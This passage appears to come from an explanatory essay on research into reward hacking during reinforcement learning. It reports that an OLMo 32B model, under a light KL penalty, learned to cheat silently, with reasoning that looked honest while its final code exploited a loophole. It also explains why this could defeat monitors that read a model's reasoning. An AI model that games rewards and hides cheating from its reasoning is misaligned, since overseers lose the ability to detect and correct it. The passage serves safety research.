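The most worrying result from Golechha and colleagues is that, at β = 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning. The reasoning looked like an honest attempt to solve the problem, but the model then used a loophole. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* presents this as a surprising result that MacDiarmid and coauthors don't describe.

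The penalty itself could explain this. Every token adds to the KL, and a chain of reasoning has far more tokens than the few lines of code that exploit a loophole. An open discussion of how to cheat may be improbable under the reference policy, especially after an instruction not to cheat. A policy can keep most of the reward and avoid much of the penalty by reasoning as the reference would and changing only the code at the end.

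Golechha and colleagues suggest that silent cheating may also explain why they saw less misalignment at the higher β, because a model that has memorized a trick without reasoning about it may be less likely to start behaving badly in general. They present both ideas as hypotheses. The penalty can't be the only cause of silent cheating, because the same OLMo model also cheated without mentioning it in runs that combined the synthetic documents with the prompt, apparently with no penalty.

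If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the penalty as a safety measure. People often monitor reasoning models by reading their reasoning. A penalty that keeps the reasoning close to ordinary human problem-solving, while the model still learns to cheat, would make the cheating harder to notice.
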